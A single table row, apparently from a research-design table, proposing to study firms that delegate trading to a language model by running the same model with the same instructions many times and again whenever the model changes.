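| Study firms that delegate trading to a language model | The same model with the same instructions | Repeat many times, and again when the model changes |
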